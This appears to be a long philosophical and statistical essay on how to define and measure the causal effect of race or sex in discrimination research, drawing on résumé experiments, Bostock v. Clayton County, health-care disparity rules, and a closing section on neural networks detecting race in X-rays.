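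The proposal also addresses a problem of timing. People have a race from birth, so nearly everything a researcher might hold constant, such as education, comes later and may be an effect of race. Holding it constant would then remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. If the treatment instead begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, the applicant's education came earlier and can't be an effect of the treatment, so the researcher can hold it constant without this problem.

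Cases of mistaken identity, such as the harassment at FedEx, are the best support for the perception view. Singh and Wodak compare two versions of a case in which an employer rejects Jamal because of his name. Jamal is Black in one version and white in the other, but the employer's belief about his race explains the rejection in both. If the white Jamal did not suffer discrimination, employers could mistreat people on racial grounds without discriminating, as long as they guessed the race wrong.

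A drawback of the perception view is that it covers only what happens after the decision-maker first perceives someone's race or gender. In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner says that the view works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for anything that happened earlier. We usually are willing to excuse employers, who didn't run the schools their applicants attended. But if a university spends less on women's sports teams because its female students show less interest in sport, stereotypes probably shaped that interest, and we might want the university to counteract them. A researcher who took the students' preferences as given would leave out the question of whether the university should do so.

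The invented lender is an extreme case because it never looked at anyone's group, so the effect of perceived race is zero. Whoever drew up the regional rule may have had a good idea of who lived where, but drawing up the rule was a separate decision, and the approval records contain no evidence about it.

*A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* develops the perception view further. In its model, people judge someone's race from names, accents, clothes and other details, and the judgement can be a matter of degree. In a 2010 poll, more than half of Black respondents saw Barack Obama as Black, but fewer than a quarter of white respondents did. Researchers should therefore measure how much the people they compare actually differ in perceived race, which the article calls the racial "first stage". An employer may see less racial difference between an Emily and a Latisha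 if he knows that both graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics than if he knows only their names.

The article finds something similar in American survey data. Controlling for education, geography and test scores greatly reduces the wage gap between Black and white workers. The same controls also reduce the differences between the groups in skin shade and in how often listeners think a speaker is Black. If employers judged race by speech, the reduction in the wage gap would be 40% smaller than it appears.

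### What a perception of race contains

In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what people perceive when they perceive race. If they perceive only skin colour or ancestry, a researcher can vary that trait and hold the rest of the file constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this view of perception is implausible because, in the United States, seeing someone as Black already brings beliefs about that person's income and criminal record.

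They cite two groups of studies in which Black names seem to prompt such beliefs. For social and economic status, they cite Fryer and Levitt (2004), Simonsohn (2016) and Gaddis (2017). Gaddis's survey shows how closely race and class are connected. According to birth records, about 80% of children with each of the names Bria and Tamika are Black, but mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. Close to 90% of respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30% associated Bria with being Black.

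For criminal records, they cite Holzer, Raphael and Stoll (2006), Doleac and Hansen (2016), and Agan and Starr (2018). Only Agan and Starr ran an experiment with names. The other two studies infer employers' beliefs from their hiring decisions when criminal histories are visible or hidden, which is less direct evidence of what employers associate with a name.

Status also influences how people classify race. Gaddis's respondents seem to have used signs of class to judge race. In an experiment by Freeman and colleagues (2011), people were more likely to classify the same face as white when it appeared with a suit than with a janitor's overalls.

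Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the consequences with an invented anthropologist, Ursula, who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. Some see her with warts and a pointed hat, and others see her with a flat hat and no warts. The society officially defines a witch as anyone who weighs less than a duck, a test borrowed from Monty Python. If the hat and warts made observers think only about the woman's weight, Ursula would be comparing reactions to two women doing the same thing. More likely, some observers see a witch casting a spell while the others see a woman talking to herself, and Ursula can study this difference without believing in witches.

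The same thing may happen when a prosecutor reads an arrest file. Researchers usually define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, like this:

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Y is the charging decision, D is the perceived race (b for Black, w for white), X is everything else in the file, and E is the average over many files. Suppose x is "no previous arrests". A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a Black arrestee than in a white one. The two files contain the same words, but the prosecutor doesn't read them the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore rewrite the estimand:

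E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

DX is the record as the prosecutor understands it, given the arrestee's race. They write it without a comma because they think the prosecutor responds to a single thing, a Black or white person with a clean record. They think it would be misleading to say that race "interacts" with the record, like saying that the effect of the letter "e" interacts with the effect of "ffect" when we read the word "effect".

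This objection is strong against the claim that these experiments isolate race from beliefs about class or crime, but much weaker against the experiments themselves. The rewritten formula is still a difference between two potential outcomes, and researchers can still estimate it by changing the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers can find out by experiment what a given cue brings to mind. But a researcher who subtracts the effect of beliefs about income can no longer justify doing so by saying that income is separate from race. She needs a view about which beliefs a decision-maker may fairly act on.

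### A bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements such as skin colour, dialect, religion, neighbourhood, wealth and social standing. Researchers can't vary the whole bundle, but they can vary some of its elements. Sen and Wasow recommend two designs, one that exposes people to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiment, and one that compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

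The lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) present dividing race into elements as a partial solution to the problems of manipulation and timing. The best elements to study are closely tied to race but can be changed. Surnames are an example, since about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 98% of those named Yoder are white.

The second design can reveal inequalities that a race column misses. Most people in Haiti identify as Black, so the column hardly varies there, and skin tone explains more of the economic differences than racial and ethnic categories do. In Guatemala, where Indigenous and Mestizo identities are more evenly distributed, the categories matter more. A researcher with only one measure of race would misjudge inequality in one of these two countries.

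The metaphor's weakness is that it has no rule for what goes into the bundle. Some lists include diet, so a study of the effects of diet might count as a study of the effects of race. In the lender's case, an applicant's region can change, and moving her from north to south lowers her chance of a loan by 30 percentage points. Whether this is an effect of race depends on whether region belongs in the bundle for group B, and the lender and its critics disagree about that.

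### Signals of race

A name on a résumé may be a signal of race rather than a part of it. Weinberger (2023) classifies such names as signals in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, using the word for cues that reliably track a category. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names on their résumés for what employers would infer from them about race.

This makes the experiment different from an ordinary intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Someone who gave out names with no regard to what they normally convey would learn little about racial discrimination. The structure, in its simplest form, is:

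category → signal → outcome

Suppose category c normally comes with signal s, and category c′ with signal s′. The researcher changes the signal from s to s′, the value it would have if the applicant's race were different, and observes the effect on the outcome. The applicant's race stays the same.

Weinberger compares this with the art market. Buyers pay far more for an original painting than for a nearly identical forgery, and the value they place on authenticity is a social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on its price, but a researcher could change what the catalogue says about it. Authenticity is still more than what the catalogue says, and by the same reasoning race can be a social status distinct from the signs by which people recognise it.

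Weinberger uses the comparison to answer Kohler-Hausmann, who rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination. She imagines a society in which Non-Royals must step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. She thinks an anthropologist who studied the effect of the capes would miss the point, because people defer to Royals and not to clothing. Weinberger agrees that the experiment wouldn't explain the hierarchy or what is wrong with it. But he thinks lending a Non-Royal the cape and stick would be a good way to test whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently.

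The signal account also covers studies in which nobody alters a cue. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't tell a driver's race in the dark. Darkness blocks the signal, so a larger racial disparity by day is evidence of discrimination. On this account, researchers also don't need to know who on a hiring committee noticed an applicant's race, or when. Those details would matter if the cause were one person's perception at one moment.

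The account is hard to apply when there are too many signals to change. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics had actors restage it with the sexes reversed. A man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures, and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Surprisingly, many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and in a woman, so this reaction may not rule out that voters discriminated against Clinton. Perhaps the male Clinton should have smiled less, but if the researchers adjust some gestures, it's hard to say which ones they should keep.

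Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals is open-ended, the claim that someone's sex caused their treatment has no clear meaning. The list also depends on moral judgement, since researchers leave an applicant's qualifications unchanged even though those qualifications also carry information about her race. A résumé experiment is therefore a much easier case than an interview, where even a joke may sound appropriate from one person and inappropriate from another.

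Weinberger's account handles mistakes about a person's race less well. He prefers to count only cases in which the signal is accurate, because people who discriminate usually identify the victim's race correctly. This implies that a white applicant whom an employer took to be Black did not suffer racial discrimination, which he admits is controversial. The perception view gives a more plausible answer here. Weinberger also says that his proposal cannot separate race from class, which is a limitation if names such as Tamika signal both.

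### Withholding judgement

Some philosophers think we should be agnostic about whether race is a cause. They argue that we should suspend judgement about a causal claim when too many unmeasured factors could explain the same data, and that this is always the case for claims about the effects of race.

One reason is a lack of comparable people. To estimate the effect of A while holding X constant, a researcher needs some people at every level of A for each value of X:

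Pr(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0

Here ε is a small positive number. This condition, called positivity, fails if every household above a certain income is white, because there are no Black households at those incomes to compare them with. Slavery and segregation produced gaps of this kind, and American data still contain few people in some combinations of race, wealth and neighbourhood.

The other reason is ambiguity. Researchers once studied the effect of cholesterol on heart disease using total cholesterol, before they understood that the total is the sum of two types with opposite effects. Raising it could help or harm the heart, depending on which type increased. "Black" may be ambiguous in a similar way. In a study of incomes, the label can cover both a recent Nigerian immigrant, whom selective immigration rules may have favoured, and an American whose ancestors were enslaved and whose family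 inherited little as a result.

Thick constructionists such as Sally Haslanger define races by their place in a hierarchy. Agnostics draw an awkward conclusion from this view. The more thoroughly a society sorts people by race, the fewer comparable people of different races there are, so the effects of race are hardest to know in the societies where race matters most.

Critics reply that income and neighbourhood are effects of race, so researchers shouldn't hold them constant. If researchers control only for things like age, they have plenty of people to compare. Agnostics answer that poverty and segregation also help to create and maintain racial categories, so causation runs in both directions. This may be true, but it is a confident causal claim about race, which fits poorly with suspending judgement. The argument from positivity also has little force against résumé experiments, where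 researchers can put any name on any file.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is Race a Cause?*, objects that we can't explain racial discrimination unless we assume that race is a cause. The two Jamals are a good reason to doubt this, since the employer's belief explains both rejections. Staying agnostic about whether race is a cause may also have little practical downside. The conference abstract *Race Causation and Underdetermination* (2022) argues that agnostics could restate, in terms they accept, any policy that depends on race being a cause.

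The philosopher James Woodward, who did much to develop the interventionist account of causation, thinks that when we can't say what it would mean to change a property, this is often a sign that causal claims about it are unclear. In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) would replace the claim that race causes poverty with claims about the particular economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage people by race. For the lender, that means asking whether redlining concentrated group B in the south, and whether the regional rule lowers approvals there. Both questions have fairly clear answers in principle, but an analyst also needs some idea of what makes a mechanism racial, or the list of mechanisms will include everything that makes people poor.

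### Two models at different levels

Mossé and colleagues, who gave the example of the Howard University graduate, keep race itself as the cause and treat it as an abstraction from more detailed features.

Philosophers often explain the idea with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. A detailed causal model of the bird has a variable for the exact shade it sees, such as scarlet, crimson, teal or navy. A simpler model has only two colours, red and not red:

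shade → pecking

red or not → pecking

An alignment connects the two models by assigning each detailed value to a simpler one. Here it assigns scarlet and crimson to "red", and teal and navy to "not red". Write τ(s) for the colour assigned to shade s. The models are causally consistent if changing the shade always has the result that the simpler model predicts:

result of do(shade = s) = result of do(colour = τ(s)), for every shade s

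The pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson but not at teal or navy, so the models pass. If it had learned to peck only at scarlet, they would fail, because making something red would only sometimes lead to a peck.

Scarlet is one way of being red, not an effect of being red, so there should be no causal arrow between them, and it makes no sense to ask what the bird would do if we removed the redness and kept the scarlet.

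For résumés, the detailed model might contain an applicant's name and college, and the simpler one only race. The following invented callback rates show how the right alignment depends on the employer:

| Name | College | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctively Black | Historically Black | 6% | 6% |
| Distinctively Black | Other | 6% | 6% |
| Distinctively white | Historically Black | 10% | 6% |
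| Distinctively white | Other | 10% | 10% |

The first employer responds only to names. An alignment that sorts résumés by name is consistent, because every "Black" résumé has a 6% chance and every "white" one has a 10% chance. The second employer responds to any sign that an applicant is Black. Sorting by name is inconsistent for this employer, because "white" résumés have a 10% or 6% chance depending on the college. An alignment that counts a résumé as Black if either the name or the college signals it is consistent for the second employer but not for the first.

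This removes the original modularity problem. Critics asked how race could change while the things that make it up stayed the same. In the abstraction model, those things can change too, because a researcher intervenes on race by changing the detailed features to a combination that the alignment maps to a different race. Modularity still has to hold within each model, so a researcher must be able to change a name without changing the college. But race and college never appear as separate causes in the same model, just as "Catholic" and "attends Mass" need not appear as separate causes in one model.

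Consistency alone can't establish the alignment. An employer who rejects people with attached earlobes also treats applicants in two consistent ways, but nobody would call the two groups races. A thin account of race would include only signs of looks and ancestry, while a thick account might add schooling, neighbourhood or dialect. Mossé and colleagues want researchers to state which account they use so that others can challenge it on moral as well as factual grounds.

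Even when everyone agrees on the features, their effects may differ. A Black name might lower an applicant's score by three points and a historically Black college by one. A race variable with only two values would then not be exactly consistent with the more detailed model. A researcher could tolerate small differences, but she would have to say how small. She could instead use more than two values, but race in the simpler model would then start to look like the detailed list it was supposed to replace.

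### When the label does nothing

An alignment might include two of the lender's features, the group label and the region. Changing only an applicant's label doesn't affect her chance of approval, but moving her from north to south lowers it from 80% to 50%. Suppose a thick constructionist counts as B anyone who has the B label or lives in the south. B then includes both northerners and southerners, whose chances differ, so the alignment isn't causally consistent. If membership in B requires both features, A has the same problem.

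The only consistent alignment that puts all four kinds of applicant into two groups divides them by region. "Group B" would then mean southerners, including the 200 from A, whom nobody in that society counts as members of B.

An analyst could leave out everyone whose label and region don't match, and compare only northerners from A with southerners from B. This comparison is consistent and gives a gap of 30 points, but it ignores 300 of the 1,000 applicants and hides that the label has no effect. Or she could average over the places where members of each group now live, which gives a gap of 12.5 points. Like the effect of total cholesterol, that figure depends on the mix being averaged, so it would change if more members of B moved north, even if the lender kept its rule.

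This result doesn't clear the lender. Its rule still burdens group B more, and a disparate impact claim doesn't require race to have caused any particular refusal. The officials behind redlining were also different decision-makers, and a model of their decisions could need a different alignment. A thick constructionist might add that the test is too strict for social categories, which rarely affect people in only one way. Even if she is right, she has to specify which of those ways she means when she uses the model.

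### Doing without essences

None of these views requires an inborn racial nature, and the perception view assumes the least. It would work even if races did not exist, just as Ursula can study beliefs about witches. Essentialism can itself be a cause on this view, since a prosecutor who believes that criminality is inborn may act on that false belief. But the view leaves out most of what happened before the prosecutor opened the file. Adding the beliefs that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe brings back some of that history, as part of what the prosecutor perceives, though researchers can then no longer say they have separated race from class.

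The bundle-of-sticks view of race doesn't explain why these particular features belong together, a question that essentialism answered wrongly. Weinberger answers that they are signs of a status that a society recognises, but he relies on sociology to describe the status and on moral judgement to choose the signs. Agnostics and Woodward avoid the question by giving up general claims about race. Giving up those claims matters little in a study of one lender's rule, but it matters more in a courtroom, where the legal question is whether someone lost a job because of race.

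Of these replies, only the abstraction model lets race be a cause while making explicit the features that constitute it. Like a race column, it gives each applicant one value, but that value depends on an alignment that can differ between employers, countries and decades. For some decision-makers, including the lender, there may be no acceptable alignment.

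## What should a test of discrimination hold fixed?

Gerald Bostock had been a child welfare advocate for Clayton County, Georgia, for ten years when he joined a gay softball league. The county soon fired him. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to treat people worse because of their sex but doesn't mention sexual orientation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay counts as sex discrimination. Part of the dispute was about whether the county would have fired Bostock if he had been a woman, and which woman to imagine.

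In Bostock v. Clayton County, the majority compared Bostock, a gay man, with a woman attracted to men. An employer who would keep her but fires him treats him worse because of his sex. The employers compared him with a woman attracted to women. The county would have fired her too, so on this comparison his sex made no difference. Six justices accepted the first comparison and three dissented.

The majority's own rule, to "change one thing at a time", can't settle which comparison is right. If we know someone's sex and which sex they are attracted to, we also know whether they are gay or straight (leaving aside people attracted to both). Changing Bostock's sex therefore has to change one of the other two facts as well. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent lists four employees:

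| Employee | Attracted to | Orientation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Gay | Fired |
| Woman | Men | Straight | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Fired |
| Man | Women | Straight | Kept |

The majority compares the first two rows, and the employers compare the first and third. Alito wrote that the majority "loads the dice" by describing the first two employees as identical except for sex. He argued that the two also differ in orientation, which matters to this employer, and that Title VII lets employers act on any trait it doesn't list, even a star sign.

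The majority replied with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. When he turns away a wowho wants to be a mechanic, he could say that he objects to people who defy gender roles and would also turn away a man who wanted to be a secretary, but nobody would accept this defence. The example is a good answer to the claim that an employer is innocent if his rule burdens both sexes equally. It is less helpful as a general guide to what a test should hold fixed, because it persuades us only if we already see a rule about gender roles as a rule about sex.

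### Three effects from one file

Leavitt offers a general way to describe such choices. In his prosecutor example, the arrest file lists the arrestee's race z (1 for Black, 0 for white) and other features v (the neighbourhood of the arrest and the prior record). ȳ(z, v) is the share of prosecutors who would bring charges based on that file.

The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white arrestees whose files otherwise match, and then averages over the different kinds of file:

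all-else-equal effect = Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] × ρ(v)

Here Σ sums over every combination of neighbourhood and record, and ρ(v) is the weight the researcher gives each combination. The weights are the same for both races.

The within-race effect lets the rest of the file vary with race:

within-race effect = Σ ȳ(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) × q₀(v)

The weights q₁(v) and q₀(v) are each combination's share of Black and white arrestees' files. Mixed effects lie between these two extremes. The researcher divides v into features f, which stay fixed, and features r, which vary with race:

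mixed effect = Σ ρ(f) × [Σ ȳ(1, f, r) × q₁(r | f) − Σ ȳ(0, f, r) × q₀(r | f)]

The outer sum runs over the fixed features and the inner sums over the free ones. The following shares of arrestees come from an invented example of Leavitt's, and we have added charging rates:

| Neighbourhood and record | Share of Black arrestees | Share of white arrestees | Charged if Black | Charged if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
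| Poor area, long record | 60% | 5% | 85% | 80% |
| Poor area, no long record | 20% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| Other area, long record | 15% | 15% | 65% | 60% |
| Other area, no long record | 5% | 60% | 35% | 30% |

In every row, prosecutors charge Black arrestees 5 percentage points more often, so the all-else-equal effect is 5 points however the rows are weighted. For the within-race effect, we average each race's charging rate over its own files, which gives 73.5% for Black arrestees and 41% for white arrestees, a difference of 32.5 points.

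A researcher who thinks a long record justifies a charge but coming from a poor neighbourhood doesn't would hold only the record fixed. Among arrestees with long records, 80% of Black arrestees and 25% of white arrestees come from the poor area, so their average charging rates are 81% and 65%, a gap of 16 points. The gap is the same among arrestees without long records, so the mixed effect is 16 points.

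Many researchers would hesitate to call the 32.5 points a causal effect, because the two sets of files differ in so much besides race. Leavitt replies that the effect is on the prosecutor, and that the question of how the same prosecutor would respond to two different files has an answer however many details differ. He thinks two opposing camps have overlooked this, and that both assume a causal effect of race requires everything else to be equal. Sen and Wasow study one racial cue at a time, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that such comparisons leave out most of what race is.

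His framework still works only if one part of race can be separated from the rest. A researcher must be able to assign either race to any file, so neighbourhood and record can't determine who counts as Black. Leavitt argues that they don't, because people assign race by actual or presumed descent. A white man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, is unusual but still white. This seems right for most American cases. Someone could still object that social position helps determine who belongs to a race, as well as what belonging involves.

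### Why one experiment is enough

Suppose researchers randomly assign files to prosecutors and record the charging rate for each of the eight kinds of file in the table (four combinations for each race). All three effects are weighted averages of these eight rates. The experiment doesn't determine the weights, so the researchers must choose them.

Leavitt distinguishes two features of the usual experimental design. One is that every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file. Researchers need this because if prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs received more Black arrestees' files and were also quicker to charge anyone, the results would mix the effect of the file with differences between prosecutors.

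The other feature is that a file's race is unrelated to its other contents. Researchers don't need this to estimate any of the effects. For example, they could mark a quarter of the files from the last row of the table as Black and three-quarters of those from the first row, then reweight the results. They only need some files of every kind that they give weight to, though the estimates become less precise if they give more weight to kinds that few prosecutors saw.

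According to Leavitt, researchers call the absence of either feature "confounding", which makes the all-else-equal effect look like a requirement of sound science. He cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles made up of randomly combined traits. In 88% of the articles, researchers gave every value of each trait an equal chance of appearing, and the main text of fewer than 4% included a theoretical reason for the choice of probabilities.

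If the statistics don't determine which of the effects to measure, the researcher has to choose. The choice depends partly on what a racial category is. Someone who thinks race is only nominal membership, meaning being counted as a member, can hold the rest of the file fixed without leaving out any part of race. For a thick constructionist, who thinks social facts are part of race, the same comparison leaves out much of what race is.

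The choice of what to hold fixed also depends on what justifies unequal treatment. Even a thick constructionist might hold some features fixed for this reason. In a study of police violence, she could compare civilians who are equally likely to be carrying a weapon openly, but let their clothes and neighbourhoods vary by race, because neither justifies force.

The all-else-equal effect also has a practical drawback when two groups differ greatly. In the table, the two middle rows are fairly common among both races but cover only 35% of each. A researcher who uses only those rows ignores most arrestees, but if she adds the other two, she has to give weight to files that describe only 5% of one race.

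### Hispanic voters and two accents

Leavitt reanalyses a 2024 experiment by Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta to show how much the choice of what to hold fixed can matter. In the experiment, a national sample of Hispanic adults rated a fictional state representative running for re-election. A written introduction called him either Josh Martin, who is white, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. Participants then heard a speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded all the speeches. Each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined trust, liking, voting intention and feeling represented.

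For the two versions with Spanish, the average ratings were:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Participants clearly preferred the native accent, but they rated the two candidates almost identically when both had the same accent. To choose the weights, Leavitt used data on real candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 4% of the 49 Anglo candidates and 83% of the 77 Hispanic candidates had a native accent, or 52% overall. The rest had an American accent.

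The within-race effect uses each group's own accents:

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10

The all-else-equal effect uses the combined shares for both candidates:

0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

The 95% confidence interval for the within-race effect runs from 0.04 to 0.15, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the all-else-equal effect runs from −0.05 to 0.03, which is consistent with no effect. The experiment therefore gives evidence that Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates only when accent varies with ethnicity.

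Leavitt concludes that these voters do reward a Hispanic candidate, as long as he is Hispanic in the way real Hispanic candidates usually are. A sceptic could say that they reward good Spanish and would reward Josh Martin just as much for it, and the table supports the sceptic on what participants were responding to. But few Anglo candidates speak Spanish with a native accent, so Leavitt's figure is the better guide to how Hispanic voters will respond to the candidates they actually hear.

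The contrast also covers only the speeches with some Spanish, which makes it less stark. When the speech was entirely in English, participants preferred the Hispanic candidate even though the recordings were identical. The confidence intervals also treat the weights as given, so they don't account for the possibility that 126 past candidates are a poor guide to future ones.

### When researchers vary only a name

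In many experiments, researchers control a cue such as a name, and the decision-maker infers other traits from it. If a case file gives only a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, a prosecutor may infer a race, a neighbourhood and a criminal record. The researchers can't choose which of these inferences to hold fixed.

They can still estimate an effect of perceived race for people whose perception the name changes:

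effect = change in average rating / change in the share who perceive the candidate as Hispanic

This requires that nobody takes Josh for Hispanic and Josué for white. It also requires that if a name doesn't change someone's perception of race, it doesn't change their other impressions either. In the English version of the voting experiment, the Hispanic name and label raised the share who perceived the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points. The estimated effect on ratings was 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20.

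That figure probably isn't an all-else-equal effect. In a separate survey, people rated "Josué" as sounding much more foreign than typical white names, and somewhat more working-class and less Republican. Leavitt counts such impressions as part of the effect of perceived race, a position close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view of perception.

In both Spanish versions the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero, partly because accent influenced which ethnicity people perceived. When the Anglo candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of participants took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. When the Hispanic candidate spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35% took him to be white, compared with 6% in English. These shifts are some of the study's best evidence that listeners don't treat language and ethnicity as separate traits.

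Most studies that use names to signal race don't ask decision-makers what race they perceived. They can therefore estimate only the numerator of the fraction, which understates the effect on decision-makers whose perception changed.

### The lender's two answers

For the invented lender, the all-else-equal effect is zero, because A and B have the same approval rate within each region (80% in the north and 50% in the south). The within-race effect of belonging to B uses the regions where each group's applicants live:

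(¼ × 80% + ¾ × 50%) − (⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50%) = 57.5% − 70% = −12.5 points

This equals the raw gap in approval rates only because the lender applies one rule to everyone. If it employed several loan officers and the strictest happened to handle more of B's files, the raw gap would include differences between officers. The within-race effect excludes those differences because it compares how the same officers would respond to each group's files.

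The −12.5 points mean that the lender is less likely to approve a typical file from B than one from A, not that it reacted to anyone's group. The zero is therefore closer to what a court would want to know about disparate treatment, and the −12.5 points are a starting point for a claim of disparate impact.

### Allowable differences in health care

In *Unequal Treatment*, a report requested by Congress, the US Institute of Medicine tried to say which differences in medical care between groups are justified. The report defines a health care disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to "access-related factors or clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention".

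Researchers call differences in care allowable if they arise from patients' needs or preferences, and non-allowable otherwise. If white patients have more heart surgery because more of them have blocked arteries, the difference is allowable. A disparity is the non-allowable difference, and discrimination is the part of it that comes from doctors' biases, stereotypes and uncertainty about minority patients. The rest of the disparity comes from how health systems and regulations work.

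A feature can be allowable in some circumstances and not in others. In a footnote, the committee counts a patient's preference only if the patient fully understands the options. If a doctor explains an operation badly and the patient refuses it, the refusal may be a source of disparity. An analyst who sees only "patient declined" in the records can't tell whether the patient understood the options.

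McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) turned the rule into a calculation for outpatient mental health care, using a survey of 9,585 people. They statistically adjusted the health of Black and Latino respondents to match that of white respondents but did not adjust income, which makes the result a mixed effect in Leavitt's terms. They found significant disparities for both groups. These were larger than the disparities found with other common methods, because they included care that people missed because they had less money.

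This reading of the rule is open to question. The definition excludes differences due to "access-related factors", and the National Academies Press report gives insurance status and income as examples. McGuire and colleagues instead take the rule to cover any difference in treatment or access that health and preferences don't justify. Their version may be the better measure of injustice, but a test based on it would not hold income fixed, while a test that followed the exclusion would.

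Even researchers who agree on which features to hold fixed can hold them fixed in different ways. In *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, Choi (2024) studied 5,380 intensive care patients. About 36.4% of Black patients and 38.3% of white patients received right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure pressure. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which can be a medical reason for the procedure, so part of any gap may be allowable.

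Choi's method gives patients weights that make the two groups alike in both health and socioeconomic status, and then reverses the socioeconomic part:

weight for a Black patient = e(status) / e(health, status)

Here e is the estimated chance that a patient with those characteristics is Black. White patients get a similar weight, with 1 − e in place of e. After weighting, Black and white patients of the same socioeconomic status have similar health, while each group keeps its own mix of incomes and education. Choi presents the result as a descriptive comparison because nobody can manipulate a patient's race. Choi also accepts that this is only one way to apply the rule.

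This order of adjustment can produce a gap between groups even when doctors respond only to need. Suppose 60% of group B and 20% of group A are poor. In both groups, half of poor people and a tenth of everyone else are ill, and doctors treat all the ill and nobody else. People with the same income are already equally healthy in both groups, so every weight is 1 and the adjustment changes nothing. The method gives treatment rates of 34% for B and 18% for A, a 16-point difference. Leavitt's mixed effect, with illness fixed, would be zero, but his formula can alter each group's overall mix of incomes, which Choi set out to preserve.

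### Where each choice can mislead

A within-race effect can count justified differences as discrimination. In the charging example, 16.5 of the 32.5 points arise because more Black arrestees have long records. A prosecutor could reasonably say that repeat offenders deserve to face charges more often. A critic could reply that police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so residents there acquire longer records for the same behaviour. The charging data can't settle this argument. Leavitt suggests researchers might report several effects side by side, so readers can see how far a finding depends on the choice of effect. In this example, the reported effects would be 5, 16 and 32.5 points.

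An all-else-equal effect has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how a decision-maker disadvantages a group. An official could adopt the lender's regional rule to keep members of B from getting loans. The effect would be zero, just as it would be if he had adopted the rule without knowing about B.

Leavitt allows researchers to weight files by how typical they are of a group, for instance by how close they come to a prototype, which raises a separate concern about essentialism. In a study with names, DeShawn and Jamal might count for more than less distinctive names. He says the weights describe social patterns or expectations, not how authentically Black anyone is. But if the weights come from people's ratings of who looks or sounds typical, they reflect the raters' stereotypes. The result then describes how decision-makers treat a stereotype, which may be worth knowing but differs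 from how they treat the group's actual members.

Weights from real populations are safer. They represent a group as a range of different people, including the 17% of Hispanic candidates with American accents, which is hard to reconcile with a shared essence. Still, in the charging example, only 5% of Black arrestees come from a wealthy area and have no long record. Prosecutors could treat them very badly without changing the within-race effect much.

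Averages would also have missed the discrimination the majority found in Bostock's case. The employer fires the man and keeps the woman among employees attracted to men, and fires the woman and keeps the man among employees attracted to women. If the two comparisons have equal weight, they cancel out, and the all-else-equal effect of sex is zero. The within-sex effect is also zero if the same share of men and women are gay.

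The U.S. Supreme Court avoided this problem by reading Title VII as protecting individuals, not groups. It relied on a 1978 case in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The employer said this made the scheme fair between the sexes, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. An auditor looking for this kind of discrimination should therefore check the effect for each kind of file before averaging the effects.

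## Do AI models themselves treat social groups as having essences?

Neural networks now make many automated decisions, and they often learn racial and gender categories that their developers didn't intend from the large numbers of examples they are trained on. A network can distinguish two groups without treating them differently. It may also describe both groups favorably but still reject members of one more often.

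Essentialism is the belief that a social group has an inborn nature, so it involves more than telling groups apart. We can ask whether a network's outputs follow this pattern without deciding whether the network has beliefs.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it. Their three main datasets held about 680,000 chest X-rays, and the labels were the races that patients had reported. The table shows how well different kinds of information identified Black patients, measured by AUC (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect):

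| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a dataset not used in training | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

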